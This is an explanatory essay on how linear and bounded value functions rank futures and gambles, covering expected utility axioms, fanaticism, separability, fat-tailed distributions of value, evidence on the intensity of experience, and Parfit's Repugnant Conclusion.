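# Linear and bounded value: how the shape of a value function changes which futures look good

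## What the shape of a value function is

In population ethics and decision theory, a value function gives each possible future a number so that one gamble over futures is better than another exactly when its expected number is higher. (The expected number is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.) The shape of the function is how fast the number changes as more resources go to good or bad use. On a linear view, the most value anyone can achieve grows in proportion to the resources available, so a civilisation with twice the galaxies can be worth twice as much. Other views, which philosophers call bounded above, have a ceiling, a fixed amount of positive value that no possible future can exceed. A view with a ceiling may also have a floor, a fixed amount of negative value that no future can fall below, or it may set no limit on negative value.

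Two people can agree about which of any two futures is better but disagree about the shape of the value function, which can lead them to choose differently when they face a risk. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, gives a clear example. Slightly simplified, the choice is between a guarantee of a happy, free and peaceful society around one star, which the essay calls common-sense utopia, and a 0.001% chance of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, with extinction otherwise.

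On a linear view the gamble is far better, because the prize is so much larger than one solar system that even a one-in-100,000 chance of it outweighs the guarantee. The guarantee is far better on a view with a low ceiling, since common-sense utopia already has a good share of all the value there could be. Many people find the linear conclusion fanatical, meaning that it puts a tiny chance of an enormous good above the certainty of a very large one. But ranking the gamble higher doesn't settle whether to take it. Forethought points out that someone could hold a linear view and also accept a rule against taking such gambles.

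### The sizes involved

Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people alive at any time, all of them very happy. They are free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Most readers would probably call this a triumph. People can live beyond Earth, but the essay treats the whole society as fitting inside our solar system.

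The accessible universe is much bigger than that, though finite. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that, because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal leaving Earth today could only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which Ord calls the affectable universe, holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, these limits may not hold. Forethought estimates that the affectable universe contains 20 billion galaxies and about 10^22 stars. If each star counts as one star system, common-sense utopia uses one part in 10^22 of what humanity could reach. The star count is rough, but a tenfold error would not change the verdict on the opening gamble under any of the views above.

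### How gambles give value a scale

To compare gambles, we need to measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank the outcomes from worst to best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella scores 10, staying dry with one scores 5, and getting wet scores 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected score of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected score of 4.4 against 4.

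Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to measure how much a person values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between it and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale of value.

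The same procedure works for whole futures. Forethought gives extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. A future in between has value p if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction.

The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed view of the probabilities. Which future that is can depend on the moral view. A mostly-great future is one worth more than 0.5, but value does not jump at that threshold. Going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth as much as going from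 0.1 to 0.2, because each step is worth the same ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of the best feasible future.

We can value futures worse than extinction with the same kind of comparison, but with extinction as the certain outcome. The alternative is a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of a terrible future W. If the gamble is exactly as good as extinction, its expected value, p × 1 + (1 − p) × v(W), equals 0, so v(W) = −p/(1 − p). W is worth −1 if this requires a p of 50%, and −9,999 if it requires a p of 99.99%.

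The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention. Amsterdam could instead score 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok would score 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how any gamble compares with the alternatives. So giving extinction a value of 0 doesn't mean that extinction doesn't matter, just as 0 degrees Celsius doesn't mean there is no heat. "Twice as good" also has a meaning only once someone has picked a zero. In Forethought's usage, one future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is as good as a guarantee of the second.

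### What the method assumes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles fits some value function of this kind if and only if it meets four conditions, usually called axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
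- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

Not every moral view meets these conditions. Completeness is doubtful when the goods at stake are very different in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a person thinks some futures are incomparable, assigning one number to each future cannot capture their whole ranking, because any two numbers can be compared. Certain incomplete views are still compatible with measurement on a ratio scale, the kind used for length, according to a result by Erik Carlson that Forethought cites.

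Continuity guarantees that a break-even probability exists. Someone violates continuity if she thinks that no improvement on common-sense utopia, however large, could justify any added chance of extinction, however small. She ranks a sure best feasible future above common-sense utopia but every gamble with some risk of extinction below it, so there is no p at which the gamble and common-sense utopia are equally good. Some philosophers defend such lexical rankings, in which one consideration takes absolute priority over another, as a way to make sense of the precautionary principle. The usual reply is that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will still cross a road to pick up a $10 note. This reply has some force against people who claim absolute priority but live like everyone else, though it does less to show that the view is false.

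Expected utility theory began as an account of one person's preferences, but the philosopher John Broome reads its numbers as measuring which outcomes are objectively better, and discussions of the value of the future mostly follow him. The theory's axioms constrain how a view ranks prospects but not what people may do, so someone can accept them without believing that the right act is always the one with the best results.

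### A running example

The three functions below are this report's own illustrations, chosen because they have simple formulas and make the differences easy to see. No source proposes them as the truth about value. Let x be the number of star systems' worth of good in a future minus the number of star systems' worth of bad, with common-sense utopia as the unit. Extinction is x = 0, and the best feasible future fills every accessible system, so x = 10^22.

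- Linear: the value is x/10^22.
- Ceiling and floor: the value is 1 − 2^(−x) when x is positive, and the mirror image, 2^x − 1, when x is negative.
- Ceiling without floor: the value is 1 − 2^(−x) when x is positive, and 0.693x when x is negative.

With the ceiling, each additional star system closes half of the remaining gap to 1. The curve's slope at zero is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The third function uses the same slope for its straight line on the negative side, so the line joins the curve without a kink.

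| Future | x | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10^22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every star system in an average galaxy | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| Ten common-sense utopias | 10 | 10^-21 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 10^-22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One star system of net bad | −1 | −10^-22 | −0.5 | −0.693 |
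| Ten star systems of net bad | −10 | −10^-21 | −0.999 | −6.93 |

(Strictly, the curve only approaches 1, but at 10^22 star systems the shortfall is too small to matter.)

The opening gamble has an expected value of 0.00001 on all three functions. On the linear function, that is 10^17 times the value of common-sense utopia, and the gamble would still be better at any chance of success above one in 10^22. On the other two, common-sense utopia is worth 50,000 times as much as the gamble.

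The functions also rank options differently when no probability is astronomically small. One example is the choice between a guarantee of one common-sense utopia and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of ten of them and extinction otherwise. On the linear function, the gamble has an expected value of 2.5 and the guarantee has 1, while on the others the gamble has about 0.25 and the guarantee about 0.5. A person who rejects the linear answer here therefore can't attribute the problem to tiny chances alone.

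How low the ceiling is matters as much as whether there is one. If the curve is stretched so that it reaches half its height at a trillion star systems instead of one, the value of common-sense utopia drops to about 7 × 10^-13. The function still has a ceiling, but the opening gamble is again the better option. Even the low ceiling in the example favors some large risks. Since common-sense utopia scores 0.5, a 60% chance of the best feasible future is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, despite a 40% risk of extinction. Many people would be unwilling to accept that, and to avoid it they would need a function on which common-sense utopia scores at least 0.6.

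The example simplifies by treating all good uses of a star system as equally good. On many views, some would be far better than common-sense utopia, and accounting for this would lower that utopia's linear score further. The example also subtracts bad from good before applying the curve, which is called joint aggregation. A view could instead apply a curve to each separately and add the results.

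### Usefulness, value and risk

A value function that flattens out is easily confused with the economic idea that money is worth less to a person the more of it she has. Daniel Bernoulli argued for that idea in 1738. In his example, a rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket offering an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper would be foolish to do so. Bernoulli's claim is about how useful resources are to a person, and someone with a linear view of value can accept all of it. A tenth loaf does little for a woman who has eaten nine, but a great deal for someone who has eaten none. On a linear view, the resources of a second star system matter because they can support a second hundred billion people, not because they make the first hundred billion richer.

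A ceiling on value is a different and more contentious claim. In the running example, the first common-sense utopia adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds about 0.001. People in the tenth are as happy as people in the first, and their lives are just as good for them, but those lives add less to the value of the whole. Facts about appetites or bank balances could not establish that lives count for less in this way.

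Attitudes to risk complicate this further, because the scale comes from gambles. As long as x captures everything that matters, all three functions rank futures that are certain in the same order, with more x being better, and differ only over risky prospects. So the same curve could describe two different people. One thinks that ten common-sense utopias are less than twice as good as one. The other thinks they are ten times as good, but hates the prospect of extinction so much that she wants very favourable odds before risking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics of standard decision theory object that it conflates aversion to risk with attitudes to quantities.

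One response is to represent caution separately from the value of outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory does this by adding a second function, which describes how a person trades chances of good things against risks of bad ones. Part of the theory's appeal is that it fits a well-known pattern of choices, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so Independence rules out this combination of preferences, and no value function over the sums of money can produce it. Buchak's theory allows it by weakening that axiom.

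The other response is to keep the axioms but be modest about what the numbers mean. In *Expected utility*, the economist Quiggin (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal character of their utilities, the information about distance as well as order, had any normative significance. Forethought's essay defines how much value a future has by these numbers. That is a reasonable stipulation for comparing prospects, but some alarming claims then have a narrower meaning than they seem to. For example, anyone with a linear view must say that common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the value available. This means that a very small chance of something far larger would be better, even though utopia's hundred billion inhabitants are exactly as happy on the linear view as on the others.

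## When value grows in proportion to resources

Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view. It values a population by summing the wellbeing of everyone in it, so a second common-sense utopia adds as much value as the first. Value is only approximately proportional to resources, however. A civilisation that doubles its resources might more than double what it achieves, since a larger population can specialise and trade more, and at other scales the returns might fall. But the universe looks much the same everywhere at the largest scales, so Forethought assumes that these effects level off. On that assumption, a thousand galaxies should support roughly a thousand times as many good lives as one.

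Prioritarian and critical-level views are linear in the same way. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and critical-level theorists count only how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive threshold. Both adjust the value of each life and then add up the results, so twice as many lives of the same kind are worth twice as much. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call such views additively separable and contrast them with views like average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their average wellbeing.

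### Separability

A view is separable if the value of one part of the world does not depend on what exists in the other parts. Suppose n distant regions contain identical societies. If each region contributes an amount v whatever the others contain, the total is nv, and doubling the number of regions doubles the value. This is impossible if total value has a ceiling, because at some point another region must add less than the one before.

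Linear and bounded views can rank gambles differently. Suppose two star systems are too far apart to affect each other. In one lottery, a coin flip either gives both systems a common-sense utopia or leaves both empty. In another, the coin decides which system gets a utopia and which stays empty. Each system has a 50% chance of a utopia in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good if each system contributes value independently, as it does on a linear view. On the ceiling-and-floor function from the running example, the all-or-nothing lottery has an expected value of 0.375 (half of the 0.75 that two utopias score), and the other has 0.5. Someone with that function cares whether the two systems' outcomes are correlated, even though nobody living in either system would notice.

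The best-known argument for separability is an objection to average utilitarianism. Whether a happy child raises the average depends on how happy everyone else has been, including the ancient Egyptians, so a couple would need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have one. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* credits the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984. Full separability between all pairs of people is the simplest way to avoid every problem of this kind. Together with a few other conditions, such as that it doesn't matter which people are well off, it leads to the family of additive views that includes total utilitarianism. The paper also notes that some violations of separability are easier to accept than others. For example, someone can think the Egyptians are irrelevant to whether to have a child and still think that inequality between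 neighbours makes a society worse.

Additivity also follows from premises that look weaker. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) starts from two dominance principles, which roughly favour an option that does at least as well in every respect. One principle compares options across possible outcomes, and the other compares them across people. Together they imply a generalised form of total utilitarianism that adds up value over people and possible outcomes. The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory for individuals or for society.

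For a total utilitarian, adding enough people with good lives outweighs any given improvement to the lives of people who would exist anyway. An average utilitarian can prefer the improvement however many people are added, because adding them may barely raise the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) therefore think additive separability is crucial to how much weight the long-term survival of civilisation should get.

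### Faster and slower than linear

Value could also grow faster than resources, or more slowly but without an upper limit. Forethought's 2025 essay sets aside both possibilities in a footnote.

Superlinear views, on which value grows faster than resources, violate separability because each region is worth more when the others exist. They can also imply that a civilisation should take terrible gambles. If value doubled with every extra star system, a civilisation with 10^22 of them should accept almost a 50% chance of extinction to get one more. Forethought calls superlinear views "ultra-fanatical" for this sort of reason, but that description fits only if the growth is steep. If value grew with resources to the power of 1.1, a civilisation should accept about a 1.1% risk of extinction to gain 1% more resources, compared with about 1% on a linear view. Only the argument from separability has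 much force against a view like that.

The objection to unbounded views with diminishing returns is that they combine the faults of bounded and linear views. They give up separability, as bounded views do, and, as on a linear view, some prize is always large enough to justify pursuing a tiny chance of it. This is a good objection to a square-root view, on which the best feasible future is worth 10^11 common-sense utopias, so a 0.001% chance of it is worth a million.

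The fanaticism objection is less convincing against a logarithmic view. If x star systems of good are worth log₂(1 + x), the best feasible future is worth only about 73 common-sense utopias, and a guaranteed utopia is over a thousand times better than the same gamble. The gamble would be worthwhile only if the prize filled about 2^100,000 star systems. So the view is fanatical in principle, but humanity will probably never face a choice where this matters. The view also makes good futures much easier to reach, since a fifth of an average galaxy's stars would be enough for half of all achievable value. It probably deserves more than a footnote. Its main defect is that it gives up separability, as does every view with a ceiling.

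### How much scale matters

Forethought points out that if a best feasible future puts all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe to ideal use, and each adds about the same amount of value, then an ideal society that fills the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the possible value. A guarantee of that society would be exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-20-billion chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Such implications are why fanaticism is the main objection to linear views. A mostly-great future would need ideal use of more than 10 billion galaxies.

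The calculation assumes that nobody else would put the remaining galaxies to very good use. It also assumes that a best feasible future includes settling nearly every galaxy within physical reach, which doesn't follow from its definition as an outcome at the 99.99th percentile. If even an exceptionally fortunate civilisation could settle only a tenth of those galaxies, a perfect Milky Way would instead be worth one 2-billionth of a best feasible future, which is still almost nothing.

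### Value per unit of resources

The value of a future depends on what people do with the galaxies as well as on whether they reach them. On a linear view, the value of a future with nothing bad in it is the share of accessible resources in use multiplied by the average efficiency of those uses, where efficiency is value per unit of resources relative to the best use. A civilisation that uses 70% of the resources at 70% efficiency scores 0.49, just below the mostly-great threshold. One that uses all of them at 0.1% efficiency, however happy its people are, scores 0.001.

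Separability means that parcels of resources contribute value independently, so the way to get the most value is to find the best use, the arrangement with the highest value per unit of resources, and copy it as many times as possible. Nobody knows what that arrangement is. Forethought suggests that it could be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. People with different linear views will also disagree about it. For a total utilitarian, it might involve a vast number of people with fairly low wellbeing, and a future with fewer, very happy people could miss out on almost all value. A critical-level theorist might think the opposite.

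On a bounded view, the best use of resources can be just as specific as on a linear one, but a civilisation can make up for inefficiency by using more resources. On a linear view it can't, because resources put to a mediocre use are unavailable for the best one. Forethought calls a view fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view (less than 1%, say), given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

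How fussy linear views are depends on the efficiency of the uses people are likely to choose. The 2025 essay leans towards a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are fat-tailed, and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to be too. Fat tails also arise when value is a product of many factors, because a low score on one factor lowers the whole product. In the essay's toy model, the value of the future is the product of five numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

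### Extremity of the best

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against the idea that people who want to improve the long-term future should only try to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. That idea would make sense if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Futures might divide this way if the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses, a hypothesis the paper calls the extremity of the best.

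To make this precise, MacAskill and Assadi start with the distribution of efficiency that current evidence best supports, assuming that humanity avoids near-term extinction. They then compare two groups:

- **The best uses** are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the distribution.
- **Other good uses** have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as a use at the 99.9th percentile.

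The extremity of the best holds if the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as efficient as the other good uses.

Linear views can be fussy without anything so extreme. If other good uses are on average a tenth as efficient as the best, a universe full of them scores about 0.1. That is well short of mostly great, but a ratio of one tenth is a hundred times too high to count as extremity of the best. Similarly, the average future in the toy model scores about 0.03, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile.

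A fat tail doesn't guarantee such a large gap either. Suppose efficiency follows a log-normal distribution, so that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. A use at the 99.9th percentile is then about 13 times as efficient as the average if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, and about 65 times if it has a standard deviation of 2. Whether the gap reaches a thousand depends on how far beyond the 99.9th percentile the most efficient use lies.

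The real distribution can't be exactly log-normal, since some uses of resources have negative value and a log-normal distribution contains only positive numbers. The distribution also very likely has a maximum, because if value depends on conscious experience and experience depends on computation, physical limits on computation also limit the value per unit of resources. MacAskill and Assadi expect extra probability at both ends of the distribution, because some people in the future may try to maximise the good and a much smaller number may try to maximise the bad.

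### Evidence from human experience

If hedonism is true, so that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, people's experiences give us some evidence about the tail. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life or more. Forethought suspects that both were exaggerating.

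Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, used a survey to investigate whether the most intense pleasures and pains that people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 of the 110 responses after removing likely bots. Respondents named their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the top experience was as the runner-up. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 people with clear answers about pleasure, the middle half answered between 1.5 and 3.5, and the highest answer was 99.

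If each step down from the peak halves the intensity, six or seven steps cover a hundredfold range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think human experience probably spans at least that many. They also simulated people who could recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, with intensities drawn from either a normal or a log-normal distribution. The log-normal version matched the survey's answers better in every case.

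This was a small pilot, and some respondents may have exaggerated or struggled to put numbers on feelings. A more basic problem is that asking people for ratios of intensity may not produce a true ratio scale. Some psychologists used to claim that it does, but *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) calls this "highly questionable". A respondent who says "twice as intense" might mean little more than "clearly more intense".

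Even taken at face value, the answers don't show that the extremity of the best is true. The survey covers the range from the mildest experience to the most intense, and a hundredfold range is compatible with an average only a few times lower than the top. The survey also leaves out the resources needed to produce each experience, and a joy that is twice as intense might take more than twice as many.

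Research on perception gives some evidence for thin tails. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the starting intensity. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need a difference of about 20 grams at a kilogram. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If so, each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, and a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times that amount.

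Berkovich and Meiran, in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, found that Weber's law holds for pleasant feelings. Their follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law* (2024), replicated this when they asked participants about positive feelings. When they asked about negative feelings, unpleasantness followed the law but pleasantness didn't. The participants in the follow-up were undergraduates without depression. The earlier study had very few participants, and it used pictures, which can evoke only a limited range of emotional intensity, as PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law* points out. That is a serious limitation here because the dispute is about ecstasy, which is far more intense than the pleasure of looking at a picture.

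It is also unclear that Weber's law tells us how strong feelings are. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt thought the law described how people compare sensations. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make the related point that pain could get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to be sure of. The tail could also be thin within each kind of experience but fat across kinds. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding one baby is many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

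MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to consider two choices. In both, one option is a guaranteed ten years in which life is continuously as good as the best experiences you have ever had. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, after which the rest of the ten years is neutral. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, the first alternative is better only if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as your own best. For the second, it must be more than about 1,200 times as good, because three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years. The second choice is the better test because it involves no risk, so risk aversion can't explain the answer.

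Intuitively, the guarantee is better in both cases, or at least it is unclear which option is better. This is some evidence against the extremity of the best, but it is weaker than it may seem, because the choices compare the best possible experience with your own peaks, while the hypothesis compares the best uses of resources with the average of the other good ones. Suppose the best possible experience is 100 times as good as your best, which is 20 times as good as an ordinary pleasant hour. The guarantee would then be better in both cases, even though the best possible experience is 2,000 times as good as the ordinary hour.

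We may also be bad at imagining such experiences. Human brains evolved to help people survive and reproduce, not to promote wellbeing. In a few minutes, an accident can end someone's chances of having children, but nothing good could improve those chances as much in the same time. This would explain why it is easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. Beings with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

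### Why the 2026 paper is agnostic

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about the extremity of the best. In their summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, they write that the idea "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it". MacAskill also co-wrote the 2025 essay, which cites the same survey and the same passages from Russell and Dostoevsky but leans towards accepting the idea. The stricter threshold explains much of the difference, and the 2026 paper also gives more weight to the evidence for thin tails.

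It also rejects an inference that the 2025 essay partly relied on. In a footnote, the essay supports the fat tail by claiming that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. This is probably true, but it doesn't show which uses people are likely to choose. General Motors makes working cars even though almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce one.

The 2025 essay also argued that if you aren't sure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, your expected distribution is fat-tailed, because a modest chance of enormous values dominates the average. MacAskill and Assadi worry about where similar reasoning leads when the uncertainty is about morality. Suppose you think the best uses are probably 10 times as good as the rest but might be 1,000 times as good. On some methods of comparing value between moral views, the larger number dominates. But you should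 then also consider views on which the best uses are 100,000 times or 10 billion times as good, and it is hard to justify lowering your confidence in these views as fast as the numbers rise. The expected value of the best use could then exceed any finite number, which suggests that these methods give extreme views too much weight.

These comparisons are even harder without hedonism. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than ordinary enjoyment of a sunset. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, comparing wellbeing requires comparing the strength of desires in very different minds.

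It seems reasonable to be agnostic about whether there is a thousandfold gap. The claim that linear views are fussy doesn't depend on such a gap, because it requires only that most resources are likely to go to uses less than about half as good as the best. Even a very large gap wouldn't make the future all or nothing. If some groups pursue the best use and others don't, the value of the future will be roughly proportional to the share of resources controlled by the groups that do, so people with different linear views have something to bargain over.

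### Diminishing returns from infinite value

In another footnote, Forethought considers the objection that even a classical utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, might find that extra resources matter less and less. If there is some chance of producing an infinite amount of value, she might care mostly about making that chance as high as possible, and she would try the most promising method first. Suppose that method adds 1 percentage point to the probability of success, and the next two add 0.1 and 0.01 percentage points. The first method provides about 90% of the total increase, possibly using only a small part of the accessible universe.

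The same could happen with acausal trade, in which civilisations that can't communicate still cooperate by predicting what the others would do. A utilitarian civilisation would start with the most valuable trading partners, so later ones would add less. Deals with beings who might be simulating our universe would follow the same pattern.

Forethought replies that a utilitarian with these goals would still be very fussy, because the future would have to aim at something specific and unusual. This is a good reply about how resources are used, but the argument from scale still fails. If a few galaxies are enough for nearly all of the achievable value, a civilisation no longer needs to control most of the affectable universe to reach a mostly-great future.

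The footnote's other reply is that returns might not diminish. On some ways of representing infinite value, a larger infinite amount is better than a smaller one, so a utilitarian who had already produced infinite value would want to use the remaining resources to produce more. But if all infinite amounts of value are equally good, she would have no reason to continue.

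## Why some philosophers give value a ceiling

On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth one part in 10^22 of the best feasible future. Many people can't believe this, which is the simplest reason to think value has a ceiling. There are also more theoretical reasons. A ceiling on the value of extra lives might stop vast numbers of barely good lives from outweighing fewer excellent ones, and a ceiling on value as a whole prevents contradictions in gambles with unlimited prizes. These reasons don't all support the same ceiling, and only the intuition about utopia suggests a low one.

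### The intuition about common-sense utopia

MacAskill set out the intuition in March 2025 in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He described a society that is much like common-sense utopia and ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase. On his common-sense moral intuitions, this society captures at least one part in 10^22 of all possible value. If it captured less, it would be worse than a one-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society around every reachable star, with near-term extinction otherwise. MacAskill called that "wild" and said it seemed to him the most problematic of all the issues facing classical utilitarianism.

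Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, took this as a doubt about tiny probabilities. MacAskill replied that tiny probabilities were only part of the problem, and offered a second gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The expected size is two utopias, so a linear view ranks the gamble above one guaranteed utopia. MacAskill found choosing this gamble problematic too. He added that views on which value diminishes are also "really problematic", and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

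Some replies questioned whether intuition is reliable at this scale. Seth Herd, a forum user, wrote that when intuition disagrees with logic at the extremes, "it's usually the worse for intuition". He asked who exactly is worth less than the others if the sum of what is good for each person is nonlinear. In another reply, John told MacAskill that he had just admitted to being "highly scope insensitive", meaning that his concern doesn't grow in proportion to the numbers at stake. These replies come close to what philosophers call large number scepticism, the view that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such cases because we can't adequately grasp the numbers. John Broome and Michael Huemer have argued for it. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds their arguments unconvincing, as well as more empirical ones from Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton.

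The sceptics seem partly right about the first gamble. Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 10^15 and 10^22, and an intuition that would be the same for both doesn't depend on the numbers. The intuition about the second gamble is harder to dismiss, because a one-in-ten chance and a twentyfold prize are familiar quantities, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Preferring the guarantee only requires valuing 20 utopias at less than ten times as much as one. A square-root view values them at about 4.5 times as much and a logarithmic view at about 4.4 times, and neither has a ceiling. Even the intuition about the first gamble doesn't require a ceiling, since on the logarithmic view the best feasible future is worth only about 73 times as much as one utopia.

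Both gambles also threaten everyone now alive. Lukas Gloor, another forum user, said that common-sense utopia appeals to him partly because it ensures continuity for existing people, many of whom don't have life goals that need many resources. A gamble that leaves Earth safe would separate that concern from the value of scale. For example, a probe on its way to an empty galaxy could either found one utopia there for certain or take a 10% chance of founding 20 and otherwise leave the galaxy empty. I expect some people who refuse MacAskill's gamble would accept this one, and if so, their refusal of his is poor evidence for a ceiling.

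Mogensen pointed out that if value flattens out at a high enough level, some futures could still be many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that people accept an upper bound because of common sense, which makes the bound "really low in cosmic scales" and puts a solar-system utopia more than halfway to it. That judgement rules out the logarithmic view, but it is also the hardest to defend. John said that a rule on which 10^12 people are great but no more than that would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". A smooth curve has no such cut-off, but it still needs a scale, and common sense gives no reason why half of all value should be reached at one solar system rather than at one city or a thousand galaxies.

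Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, raised a different problem. Suppose we don't know whether shrimp are conscious. If they are, the world contains far more minds, so on a view with diminishing value each mind adds less. Someone who holds this view therefore gives most weight to the possibility that shrimp aren't conscious, and neglects shrimp even if the chance that they are conscious is substantial. St Jules worries that the same reasoning leads to egoism, because each person is surest of their own mind.

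These intuitions concern good futures, so they do not directly support a floor on how bad a future can be. A floor needs a separate judgement about whether one solar system of misery would already contain much of all possible badness.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objected to total utilitarianism because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have twice the total wellbeing of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each.

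Diminishing value alone doesn't prevent this. Parfit considers a sequence in which successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Ten billion lives are worth only about 24, but with enough lives the sum passes any number. If the lives instead add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Parfit's Limited Quantity View has an upper limit, like the second sequence. It holds that a smaller sum of happiness in a given period is bad unless that sum is already above a certain limit. He thought most people who accept diminishing value with such a limit would say the world's population of several billion has effectively reached it. He combined the limit with a separate claim that a lower quality of life is always bad. Together, these imply that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones.

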